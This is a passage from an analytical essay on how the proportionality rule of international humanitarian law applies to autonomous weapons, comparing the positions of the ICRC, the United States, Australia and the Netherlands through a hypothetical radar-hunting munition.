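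The ICRC considers cities the hardest places to make such assessments. Soldiers and civilians live and move close together there, and the effects of damage to water or power systems can spread far beyond the blast. Circumstances also change quickly, so a judgement that was correct when the weapon was activated may be wrong by the time it strikes.

The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not enough by themselves, because the commander's duty to cancel the attack continues after activation, even if the judgement at activation was sound. A commander also cannot choose an autonomous weapon and then argue that it left no time to intervene. Schmitt and Thurnher also accept that the law may require a weapon under human control instead, such as a remotely piloted aircraft whose operator would notice the market.

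This argument is weaker where the enemy jams communications. The ICRC (2021) lists jamming among the reasons armed forces want autonomous weapons. The law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible given the circumstances, including military considerations. An aircraft that loses its link to the pilot is therefore not a feasible alternative.

### The limits the ICRC wants

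The ICRC asks states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright. One is any weapon whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC expects this to cover weapons whose software goes on learning after activation, and probably some complex swarms. The other is any weapon that targets people directly. All remaining autonomous weapons would be subject to a combination of restrictions:

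- They may attack only military objectives by nature.
- The user must limit how long and over what area they operate.
- The user must limit the number of strikes.
- They may operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

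The last condition allows a weapon that nobody can call back, so it is less strict than it may seem. The radar munition could meet it, and already meets the first three conditions. It fails the fourth because each strike has a 5% chance of harming four civilians.

In 2021 the ICRC gave examples of places that would qualify, such as the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, a fenced-off military compound, or airspace closed to civilian traffic. Outside a desert, a 10 km by 10 km area of land with no house, farm or civilian vehicle will be hard to find.

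### How the position developed

The ICRC's earlier papers show that it did not always state its demands so strictly. It held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in March 2014 (ICRC, 2016) and began calling for internationally agreed limits in 2015. Its second expert meeting, in March 2016, brought together representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts in robotics, law, policy and ethics, according to the meeting report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Quebec meeting of June 2016 was not about autonomous weapons, and Gisel's 2018 report does not state the ICRC's own legal position.

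*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper the ICRC submitted to the GGE after consulting technical experts, already contains much of the later argument. It distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or knowing how the system will perform in a particular situation. A munition that recognises the right radar every time is reliable, but the commander may still not be able to predict whether a family will be standing beside the radar. The ICRC observed that all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable because their surroundings trigger them, and that limits on task, time, area and environment make the consequences easier to predict. The working paper does not discuss proportionality as such, but the ICRC doubted that anyone could use these weapons lawfully "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

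In May 2021 the ICRC called for binding rules for the first time, having previously left open whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. It wrote that the users of an autonomous weapon, not the weapon, must fulfil the legal requirements. It warned that circumstances could change after launch and invalidate a judgement about proportionality, and that this becomes more likely with a longer mission, a larger area, more strikes and a busier environment. But the standard it described was milder than the later one. It explained that existing limits on time, area and force aim to let users be "reasonably certain upon launching the attack" that it will comply with the law.

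The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) asked states to limit the location, time and situation of use, "including to avoid concentrations of civilians". This was more flexible than the ICRC's 2021 suggestion that armed forces use the weapons only where there are no civilians, a position it returned to in 2025. The commander of the original radar mission could probably have satisfied the 2024 wording by keeping the munition away from villages. The submission also explains what the ICRC means by human control. The law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon at every stage, but they must control its effects in each specific attack. To assess proportionality, they must be able to form reasonable expectations of the harm and the advantage.

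### "All possible strikes" and "may be expected"

The treaty forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. Read literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike is proportionate would go well beyond this, because it would also cover harm that is possible but not expected. Almost any strike could conceivably kill a passer-by, even a guided missile strike on a radar that a person has chosen.

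The literal reading also leaves out probability, which most of the Quebec experts thought relevant to the military advantage. In Gisel's example, a 50% chance that an enemy commander is in a building adds to the expected advantage of attacking it, but less than certainty would. The experts applied the same reasoning to the chance that civilians are inside. On this approach, the commander of the radar mission weighs 0.2 deaths against each radar, whereas on the literal reading the commander must ask whether four deaths would be excessive, because four people might be there.

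The ICRC probably means the phrase less literally. It asks users to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, which excludes freak accidents, and elsewhere in the same discussion it writes of the harm and the strikes that "may be expected". More plausibly, "all" refers to the range of strikes: wherever and whenever the weapon might strike within its parameters, the harm the user should expect from that strike must not be excessive. This adds nothing to the treaty if each strike is a separate attack, since the rule then applies to each one anyway.

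A difficulty remains, because someone has to decide how finely to divide the possible strikes. A strike beside the village clearly counts as one, which the commander must assess separately from strikes in open country. It is less clear whether a strike on a radar while a family has stopped on the road beside it counts as another. Any commander could foresee that a family might stop there. If this is a separate possible strike, the harm to consider is four deaths rather than an expected 0.2, and the assessment again ignores how likely the family is to be there. A person aiming a guided missile can often look at the road first, but the user of the radar munition cannot and has to work with probabilities.

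The ICRC does not make this distinction. Its comments on swarms suggest some distrust of probabilities. If a commander can predict a swarm's behaviour only through probability distributions, the ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that the commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. But that passage is about weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so it is weak evidence of how the ICRC would treat the 5% chance in the radar mission.

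### A rule for places without civilians

Limiting the weapons to places without civilians would almost remove the difficulty, because the expected harm would be close to zero however the commander divides up the possibilities. But there would then be very little to weigh against the military advantage, so the limit mostly avoids the need for a proportionality assessment. It would also rule out some lawful attacks. A commander could well conclude that an expected 0.2 deaths is not excessive for destroying a radar that protects an entire front, but the ICRC's limit would still prohibit launching the munition.

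The ICRC describes the limit as a way to reduce the risks that civilians will be within range of a strike and that events after activation will overturn the commander's assessment. The commander still has to judge whether civilians will stay away for two hours and whether a strike could harm people indirectly from a distance. Other people can check these forecasts of fact against maps, surveillance and the eventual outcome, but they cannot check in the same way whether four deaths were too many to accept for destroying a radar. This is a good argument for the limit when a weapon acts on a judgement made hours earlier, though as a proposal for new law rather than an interpretation of the existing rule.

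The ICRC's statements on this point differ. It writes that its recommendations are grounded in existing law, and that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of the limits. That is plausible for unpredictable weapons, which the law already forbids if nobody can direct them at a military target. It is much less plausible for the limit on where weapons may be used, because existing law lets armed forces use weapons near civilians under certain conditions. Elsewhere the ICRC describes the new limits more precisely, as "additional and complementary" to existing law.

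By August 2026 the ICRC was openly asking for more than existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it accepted the GGE's draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but wanted additions that would strengthen the law "beyond existing IHL". It proposed wording for two additions that were not in the draft, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting their targets to military objectives by nature. It offered no wording for the limit to places without civilians, although it referred to its 2025 paper for the other elements that a treaty would need.

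### Objections and the precedent of mines

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the 2021 position nuanced. He told Defense One (2021) that it took account of the views of campaigners, some of whom wanted a total ban, and of the US government, which had pressed for compliance with existing law. He expected many states to be guided by it.

Schmitt's complaint that critics demand more of machines than the law demands of soldiers would also apply to the ICRC. The ICRC replies that humans use both autonomous and ordinary weapons, so the comparison should be between people using each kind, not between machines and soldiers. It would compare people who use ordinary weapons against targets they choose with people who use autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons add to whatever difficulty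 people already have in foreseeing the effects of their attacks.

The ICRC is right about who is being compared, but its conclusion does not always hold. It assumes that the person with the ordinary weapon knows more about the target's surroundings. That is often true, but Gisel reports that the Quebec experts described soldiers in an ambush who cannot raise their heads to look for civilians and simply shoot towards the source of fire. Artillery crews who answer a call for support may know little more. A radar-hunting munition over open country could well be more predictable. The ICRC's reply is most convincing where a practical alternative would let someone look at the target first.

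Other critics think that existing law and national measures are enough. The ICRC answers that states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons, so common rules would give developers and commanders certainty. It fears that without them, practice will gradually erode the protection of civilians.

It supports this with the history of mines. States agreed in 1907 that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. They adopted the first CCW protocol on landmines in 1980 but soon found it insufficient, and in 1996 they added requirements for fencing, monitoring and a limited active life. A year later most states decided that even these rules did not protect people well enough and banned anti-personnel mines.

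This history shows that general rules on attacks did not prevent a weapon that strikes by itself from doing great harm, and that states can agree on stricter rules. It gives less support to strict limits on a radar munition. The ban does not cover mines that target vehicles, which remain lawful under restrictions. A mine may also stay in the ground for years, while the munition searches for two hours.

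The ICRC also argues that the most successful bans came before armies had fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets. That is a reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people, since in 2021 the ICRC knew of none in use except mines. The argument does not apply to autonomous weapons that target radars, because armed forces already have them.

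## The United States: the law binds people, and the weapon need not judge

The United States shares the ICRC's premise that the law binds people, not weapons, but it leaves commanders much more freedom. In its view, nobody has to build legal judgement into a weapon, because a commander can comply before activation by knowing enough about the weapon and where it will operate. It accepts no general rule that would keep these weapons away from civilians or confine them to objects that are military by nature.

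### People have duties and weapons do not

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, published in 2015 and updated in 2023, sets out the legal theory in section 6.5.9. It states that the law of war does not specifically prohibit or restrict autonomy in weapons. It describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and its more advanced examples are Aegis, which defends warships, and a ground-based system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

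According to the manual, the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons. An inanimate object cannot have an obligation, so the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. The weapon may still make factual determinations, which in the manual include selecting a target and even deciding whether to fire.

On the American theory, firing beside a crowd is a factual matter for the weapon, odd as that seems, because the person has already dealt with the legal part. The weapon only has to check whether the conditions that the person set are met. The person must refrain from using the weapon if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The lawyers add that the duty to take feasible precautions may be more demanding for users of sophisticated autonomous weapons, who may have to monitor the weapon, for example, or make it deactivate itself after a certain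 time.

For the radar mission, this means that a person assesses proportionality in advance and the munition checks only the target profile and the mission parameters. If a market opens that nobody could have foreseen, the commander has not broken the proportionality rule, but failing to monitor the munition when monitoring was feasible could breach the duty to take precautions.

The manual also defines military advantage broadly. Commanders may consider the advantage from an attack as a whole, in the context of the full war strategy, and not just the immediate tactical gain. Suppose the commander knows beforehand that the market will open. The ICRC would require a separate assessment of the strike beside the market, where 10 deaths are expected. An American commander could more easily weigh the 10.6 expected deaths from the whole mission against the suppression of the enemy's air defences.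 The duty to take precautions would still apply, and excluding the market from the search area would probably do little to hinder the mission.

The premise that the law binds people settles less than the manual suggests, because it doesn't determine whether a person must judge every strike or the mission as a whole. That depends on what an attack is and how much the person responsible for it must know about it, which requires a further argument.

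### The working papers of 2017 to 2019

The United States developed its theory in a series of working papers for the GGE. In the first, from November 2017, it argued that a weapon does not need to determine whether its target is a military objective, as long as a person can use the weapon in a way that respects the principle of distinction. Schmitt and Thurnher had made the same point with their example of tanks in a remote desert.

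A March 2018 paper listed possible benefits for civilians. Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves, software could make commanders more aware of civilians, and better models could improve estimates of an attack's effects. Machines could also reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence, because an uncrewed vehicle can wait when soldiers under attack might not be able to. These are good reasons to want some autonomous functions, but most of them do not require the weapon to select its targets. A person could approve each strike using the same sensors and estimates.

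*Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the March 2019 paper, examines how the rules apply to different uses of autonomy. The easiest case is a weapon, such as a homing munition, that uses autonomy to hit a specific target or group of targets that a person has chosen. The person assesses proportionality in the usual way, and the autonomous function makes the weapon more likely to hit the intended target.

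Software can also inform a human decision, for instance by estimating the damage around a target. In the American view, IHL allows commanders to rely on such tools as long as they decide in good faith on the information available to them. A commander who knew that the estimates were unreliable in cities could not justify a strike on a city street by citing a low estimate.

Proportionality is hard to assess when a weapon selects and strikes targets that its user did not know about at activation. The user cannot inspect each target's surroundings, so they have to base the assessment on how the weapon performs and which civilians are likely to be in the area while it operates. The precautions that the United States has listed for such weapons include warnings to aircraft and shipping, monitoring, and mechanisms that make a weapon harmless, such as rounds that destroy themselves in flight and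 torpedoes that sink if they miss.

The radar munition belongs to this last case. Its commander needs to know from testing how often the seeker mistakes a civilian lorry for a radar, and from intelligence who uses the roads. The intelligence is usually weaker. If the chance that four civilians are near a radar is 20% rather than 5%, the expected deaths rise from 0.2 to 0.8 per strike and from 0.8 to 3.2 for the mission, even though the munition performs exactly as it did in its tests. Some of the listed precautions would not help much either. A warning to shipping can clear an area of sea, but a public warning before the radar mission would also prompt the radar crews to switch off and leave.

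The American theory therefore depends on the quality of the commander's information, and the law requires only the information a reasonable person could have obtained. The ICRC considers this too risky for a weapon whose targets are still undetermined, and proposes fixed limits on where armed forces may use it. The United States would let the commander decide whether the information is good enough.

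### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon also has an internal policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, which is in some respects stricter than its reading of the law. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense amended it slightly in 2017 and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the same number.

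Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, called the new edition the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. The radar munition counts as autonomous because its commander has chosen a type of radar, not particular radars. The directive does not cover mines.

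The directive's best-known sentence requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 edition by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The judgement must be that of commanders and operators, so a weapon whose engineers had already made every important choice would not comply.

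Testing must also give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within the timeframe, area and other relevant constraints that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or get further input from an operator. The radar munition would have to end its engagement when its two hours ran out or when a radar moved out of the square.

This protects civilians only as far as the commander's intentions do. When the market opens, the munition is still within all its limits, so it has to stop or request operator input only if the commander has also made the absence of crowds a condition of the strike and the munition can detect a crowd. The directive would allow such a condition, or a preset harm threshold, but requires neither.

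The directive also requires the Pentagon to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to look for behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. Significant software changes lead to more testing, and the Pentagon must monitor whether changes in the environment require it too. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain, whereas the ICRC would ban weapons that their users cannot sufficiently understand and explain.

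### Where proportionality comes in

The directive does not use the word "proportionality". It sets no formula for weighing harm against advantage and no maximum number of civilian deaths, and it does not require a weapon to be able to estimate harm. It also does not ban a weapon that would do the weighing itself, although the weapon's designers would have to show that it left commanders and operators an appropriate level of judgement.

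The rule applies through the general requirement that anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons follow the law of war. Lawyers must also review every such weapon the department intends to acquire or modify. Their review can establish that the radar munition has lawful uses, but not that a particular launch will be proportionate, which depends on the commander.

The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" comes closest to the proportionality rule. It covers force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including "unacceptable levels of collateral damage beyond those consistent with the law of war", with the rules of engagement and with the commander's intent. The directive's guidelines aim to minimise failures that could lead to such engagements, and the Department of Defense lists unanticipated situations on the battlefield as one cause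 of failure. So if the unforeseen market made the harm excessive, designers and testers should have tried to prevent such a strike, even if the software worked perfectly.

The same glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. Like proportionality, this standard accepts some risk for a military purpose, but it applies to a weapon's performance over many uses, so a weapon that meets it may still be the wrong one to use over a particular town.

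### Senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent".

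The most important exemption from the review covers weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they strike only equipment and an operator supervises them and can stop them before unacceptable damage occurs. Similar defences for uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, and so are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Any autonomous weapon that uses lethal force against people needs the review. The ICRC would forbid such a weapon, but the directive does not.

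The radar munition also needs the review, because it searches for targets over enemy territory. A commander could not avoid the review by sending an exempt base-defense weapon to look for radars, since use outside the exemptions requires specific approval. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment also leads to a new review, so approval to use the munition over empty desert might not cover its use over farmland.

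The deputy secretary may waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate provisions on human judgement, testing, legal review and compliance with the law of war. But the whole directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other state, and in 2026 the president ordered it to do so.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

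The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. (The administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The deadline fell on 3 September, a day before the GGE adopted its report in Geneva. The update was still pending in late July, and no replacement is publicly known, so the January 2023 edition appears to be still in force.

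The memorandum does not mention proportionality or "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to its rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to comply with the law. The new directive must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The Pentagon could meet all these requirements while keeping the 2023 sentence on human judgment, and could probably also meet them with weaker wording.

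Horowitz, who had left the government by then, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried. A week after the order, he wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

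In January, Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported. The AI company Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. The proportionality rule still applies under "any lawful use", because a disproportionate attack is unlawful. But restrictions beyond the law have to come from the Pentagon's own policy, so the wording of the new directive matters more.

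Others have focused on the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called for updating them. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande go further in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* and want the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the munitions that carry out the strikes.

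Their proposal affects who makes the proportionality judgement. Software could collect reports from hundreds of sensors, find a radar and send the nearest munition to it. Each munition would attack a target the software had selected, so it might not look autonomous by itself. The commander who switched the software on may never have thought about a village beside the radar. A wider definition would bring the software under the senior review, but would not require anyone to consider the village before the strike.

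### The draft articles of 2023

In 2023 the United States set out its approach in draft articles, which it submitted to the GGE in Geneva with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles, which are based on existing IHL, would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians or to cause incidental harm that would invariably be excessive.

The second prohibition would ban very few weapons because of the word "invariably". It would not ban the radar munition, or even a cruder weapon with a large warhead if that weapon could be used lawfully in a desert or at sea. For weapons that are not banned, the protection of civilians depends on how people use them. The articles would require users to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as distinction and proportionality demand in the circumstances.

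To this end, the seven states wrote that states could limit the types of target a weapon may engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Mechanisms for self-destruction or self-deactivation could help to enforce these limits. The ICRC wants limits on much the same things, but the articles contain no figures and no list of forbidden places, and a commander could set wide limits if the expected harm was still proportionate. The ICRC would also exclude targets that are military only because of how the enemy is using them, such as a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, while the articles would allow them.

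The four kinds of limit affect harm in different ways. If the commander of the radar mission halves the strikes from four to two, the expected deaths fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the worst case from 16 to 8. The expected deaths from each remaining strike are still 0.2, or 10 if the strike is beside the market. If the commander shrinks the square to 5 km by 5 km and the search to one hour, the munition covers a quarter of the area for half the time. This makes it much easier to find out who will be there, but it lowers the harm from each strike only if the commander uses that knowledge to avoid people. A limit on the type of target reduces the harm to bystanders only if radars of that type tend to stand further from civilians.

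The articles therefore give the commander the means to make a reliable judgement in advance, but do not specify how reliable it must be. This is consistent with the American view that the proportionality rule already supplies the standard. It will not satisfy anyone who thinks commanders need a firmer limit because they cannot see the targets.

### Why the United States objects to "human control"

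Many states wanted the GGE's text to require human control over autonomous weapons, and drafts in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States objected in 2025 and 2026 that human control is not a standard in IHL. IHL regulates whom a party attacks, what harm it expects and what precautions it takes. In the American view, a test of human control would be a new rule that could prohibit attacks that are lawful today.

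The reasoning goes back to a US working paper of August 2018 on human-machine interaction, which distinguishes control over a weapon from judgement about the use of force. An operator might control every function of a weapon but only press a button by reflex whenever the software recommends a strike, exercising full control but hardly any judgement. Conversely, some fighter aircraft have a system that takes over the controls when the pilot is about to hit the ground and hands them back once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the machine does what the pilot would want. The United States is mainly concerned with whether a machine helps commanders and operators carry out their intentions.

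The button example shows that control does not guarantee good judgement, and the reported practice of Israeli officers who approved targets under a fixed casualty limit shows that the danger is real. Few supporters of human control would deny this, but they can answer that control is often necessary for good judgement. The pilot's intention not to crash stays the same throughout the flight, whereas a commander who was willing to strike a radar may change their mind as soon as a market opens beside it. A munition that nobody can call back will then strike even though the commander no longer wants it to.

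The United States has a good case on the wording of the law. The articles on attacks in Additional Protocol I do not require human control over weapons. But they do prohibit means of combat whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires, and the American-backed draft articles also refer to controlling a weapon's effects. The ICRC's 2024 submission likewise defined human control mainly as control over effects and did not demand control at every stage. If everyone used the term this way, much of the disagreement would disappear. The United States is resisting a broader sense of the term, in which the ability to supervise or recall the weapon is a separate obligation.

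Suppose the enemy in the radar mission is jamming communications, so that nobody can watch the munition or stop it. A rule requiring that a human be able to intervene in every attack would prohibit the launch, even over land where the expected harm is close to zero. Under the American approach, the lack of a link does not by itself rule out the launch, but it makes the commander's forecast riskier and may be a reason to shorten the search.

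The White House memorandum nevertheless requires "controllability" of the AI that national security agencies adopt, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement is consistent with the US position on the law, because a government may demand more from its own equipment than it thinks international law requires. But it weakens any suggestion that control is too vague or impractical to write into a rule.

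### Whether "appropriate" sets a minimum

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new edition of Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. The criticism most relevant to proportionality is that the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", sets no minimum. An officer exercises judgement both by studying each radar before approving a strike and by authorising a week-long search over a whole province. Neither the directive nor the American working papers distinguish between the two.

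The United States replies in its August 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgement suits every case. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles over open water. If the law required them to approve each shot, some missiles would get through, and the delay would protect no civilians. A munition that searches a populated valley needs more human attention.

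This is a convincing argument against one rule for all autonomous weapons, but it does not show that minimum levels of human involvement for particular categories would be unworkable. The exemptions in Directive 3000.09 suggest they could work. To be exempt from the senior review, a lethal defensive weapon must attack only equipment, and an operator must be able to stop it. The Pentagon has already specified a level of human involvement for one kind of weapon in one setting. It could do the same for weapons that search for targets on land, for example by requiring a new check of the area shortly before launch.

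The judgement may also come too early. The directive sets no maximum time between the commander's assessment and the last possible strike, and the longer the gap, the more the assessment becomes a guess about who will be nearby. According to CSIS, a typical strike by a single first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. One of them might notice the market, although they cannot prevent every mistake. Bondar and Mande expect software to take over more of this work because there are too many drones for human crews.

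The United States can point out that its theory already deals with long gaps. Commanders must not launch if they can no longer form a reasonable expectation of the harm, and they may have to monitor the weapon if that is feasible. An honest and well-informed commander who followed these requirements might end up with limits close to those of the ICRC. But that commander would also decide whether the forecast was good enough, and after a bad strike a reviewer would have to prove that the forecast had been unreasonable. Under a fixed rule, such as a one-hour limit over inhabited land, the reviewer would only need to check how long the weapon had operated there.

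## Australia, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France: judgement before launch

Australia, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France also allow a commander to judge proportionality before a weapon starts searching for its targets. Unlike the United States, all four are parties to Additional Protocol I, and none blocked the text that the GGE adopted by consensus in September 2026. They write less than the Americans about the commander's decision and more about the process around it, in which ministers, engineers, lawyers and planners each restrict what the weapon can do. Such a long process can easily obscure who weighs the civilian harm against the military advantage.

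### Australia's system of control

In late 2018, Australia called a ban on autonomous weapons premature and wanted the Geneva talks to start from the ways armed forces already exercise control (*CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*). Australia gave its own example in a March 2019 working paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The system has nine stages (Sanders, 2024, *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*). Sanders, a former legal officer in the Australian Army, gives the example of a rifle. Before a soldier fires it, the government has decided to buy that model, testers have checked that it performs as expected, lawyers have confirmed that this performance is lawful, the soldier has learned to use it, and commanders have restricted when and how the soldier may fire.

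An autonomous weapon would go through much the same sequence. The government's strategic priorities guide what the armed forces buy and the broad settings in which they may consider using it. Designers and testers then establish what the weapon can do. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new weapons, so lawyers examine the test results before the weapon enters service. For a particular operation, commanders issue rules of engagement and targeting directives. An evaluation after the action informs all the earlier stages. Getting from the first idea to deployment may take decades.

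At most of these stages nobody could judge whether the radar mission is proportionate. Sanders writes that the calculation is "not a mathematical or linear one" and that the value of a strike changes with the military situation, the time and the place. When people program or deploy the weapon, they may still install a control that prevents it from later carrying out strikes for which these factors cannot be adequately assessed. Whoever authorises the deployment makes the proportionality judgement, perhaps a few hours before the last strike, and nobody has to intervene after that for the strikes to be lawful.

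The control could take two forms. A targeting directive might keep the munition away from inhabited land, which needs no judgement from the machine. Or the software might abort a strike when other objects appear inside the blast area, which works like a preset harm threshold of zero. Sanders lists this ability among the things a legal review would have to check. When the market opens beside the radars, the directive helps only if that part of the square was already off limits, and the sensors must detect the crowd for the software to help.

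Sanders supports the approach but finds two weaknesses in it. The approach largely describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, so an armed force could adopt it superficially and change nothing. It also spreads responsibility, so each participant may assume that someone else is responsible for legal compliance. This is a real danger for proportionality, because the lawyers might clear the munition on the understanding that commanders will keep it away from farmland, while the commander takes the clearance to mean that it may be used there.

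Officials, academics and people from the defence industry discussed the system at a University of Queensland conference and thought it needed much more detail. According to Sanders, Australia still has to decide which rules depend too heavily on context for software to account for them, and which decisions people must make in real time. Those choices would settle its position on programming proportionality.

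Australia has since co-sponsored the joint draft articles of 2023. Its 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General, summarised in United Nations (2024), has headings for human involvement and control, risk mitigation, and the use of technology in support of IHL. In 2025 an Australian delegate was one of four "Friends of the Chair" who helped the GGE's chair with outreach to other states, according to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025). Australia is therefore one of the states working for an agreed text, but this role is little evidence of how strict it wants the text to be.

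### The Dutch reports and the "wider loop"

The Dutch government has twice asked for advice on autonomous weapons from its Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the CAVV, its advisory committee on public international law. Their first joint report was *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015). It distinguishes a narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and engages a particular target, from the wider loop of military targeting, in which people set objectives, choose weapons and consider the consequences for civilians. An autonomous weapon leaves people out of only the narrow loop.

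The report's main example of an existing autonomous weapon, the Israeli Harpy, is very similar to the one in the radar mission. It flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks radars that match its programmed criteria. The two bodies wrote that such a weapon does not really make decisions, because it follows rules people have defined and responds to its sensors. The commander therefore makes the definitive decision to use force earlier, when deciding to deploy and activate the weapon.

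NATO divides the targeting process into six phases, and the report's annexe shows where each rule of IHL matters most:

1. The commander's objectives have to comply with the law in general.
2. In selecting targets, staff apply the principle of distinction and draw up lists of places they may not strike.
3. They match weapons to targets and take account of the risk to others.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces, using detailed estimates of collateral damage.
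5. Planners prepare the mission, allowing as far as possible for unforeseen events, and the weapon is activated.
6. Afterwards, staff assess the results, including any harm to civilians.

Proportionality is the main concern in phases four and five, so people assess it between the commander's decision and activation. The phases often overlap and repeat, and the report sets no maximum time between the last assessment and the last strike.

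It does set a high standard for launching. Armed forces may deploy an autonomous weapon only if it is "almost certain" that they will not violate IHL, and they cannot justify deploying one if they cannot quantify the effect on civilians in advance. The radar mission could meet both conditions. A 5% chance of four deaths quantifies the effect, and the forces need to be almost certain only of complying with IHL, which permits some civilian deaths. But if the 5% is a guess by an officer with no recent intelligence about the roads, the commander has not quantified the effect and should not launch.

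The 2015 report is weaker on changing circumstances. It accepts the duty to suspend or cancel an attack that turns out to be disproportionate, yet it defines an autonomous weapon as one that no human can stop after launch. The only real protection is then for the commander not to launch where events are unpredictable. The report does call these weapons risky in rapidly changing situations, and would hold a commander accountable for using one in an unsuitable place.

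### Whether a better machine would change the Dutch answer

In 2015 the AIV and the CAVV thought it highly unlikely that within ten years a weapon could weigh military advantage against collateral damage by itself, at least in most situations. They reasoned that the assessment is partly subjective and depends on many factors that can change quickly. They considered any discussion of whether weapons might one day apply IHL by themselves hypothetical, and added that the use of such weapons would still be subject to the same legal requirements. The ten years ended in October 2025. Anyone using such a forecast to argue against letting machines make the assessment has to update it whenever the software improves.

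The most important change in the second report, according to its full text, was an emphatic call to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones. AIV and CAVV (2021) wrote that people who decide to use a semi-autonomous weapon need a minimum understanding of the information it processes and of the context to make an informed decision. But their main reason for the ban was again that machines cannot independently apply the rules of IHL.

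The Dutch government gave a different reason. In their response to parliament, the foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), wrote that human judgement matters because IHL places the duties of distinction, precaution and proportionality on the individual who plans, authorises or executes an attack. The ICRC and the United States start from the same premise. Under that premise, the commander would keep the duty even if a munition could estimate harm perfectly.

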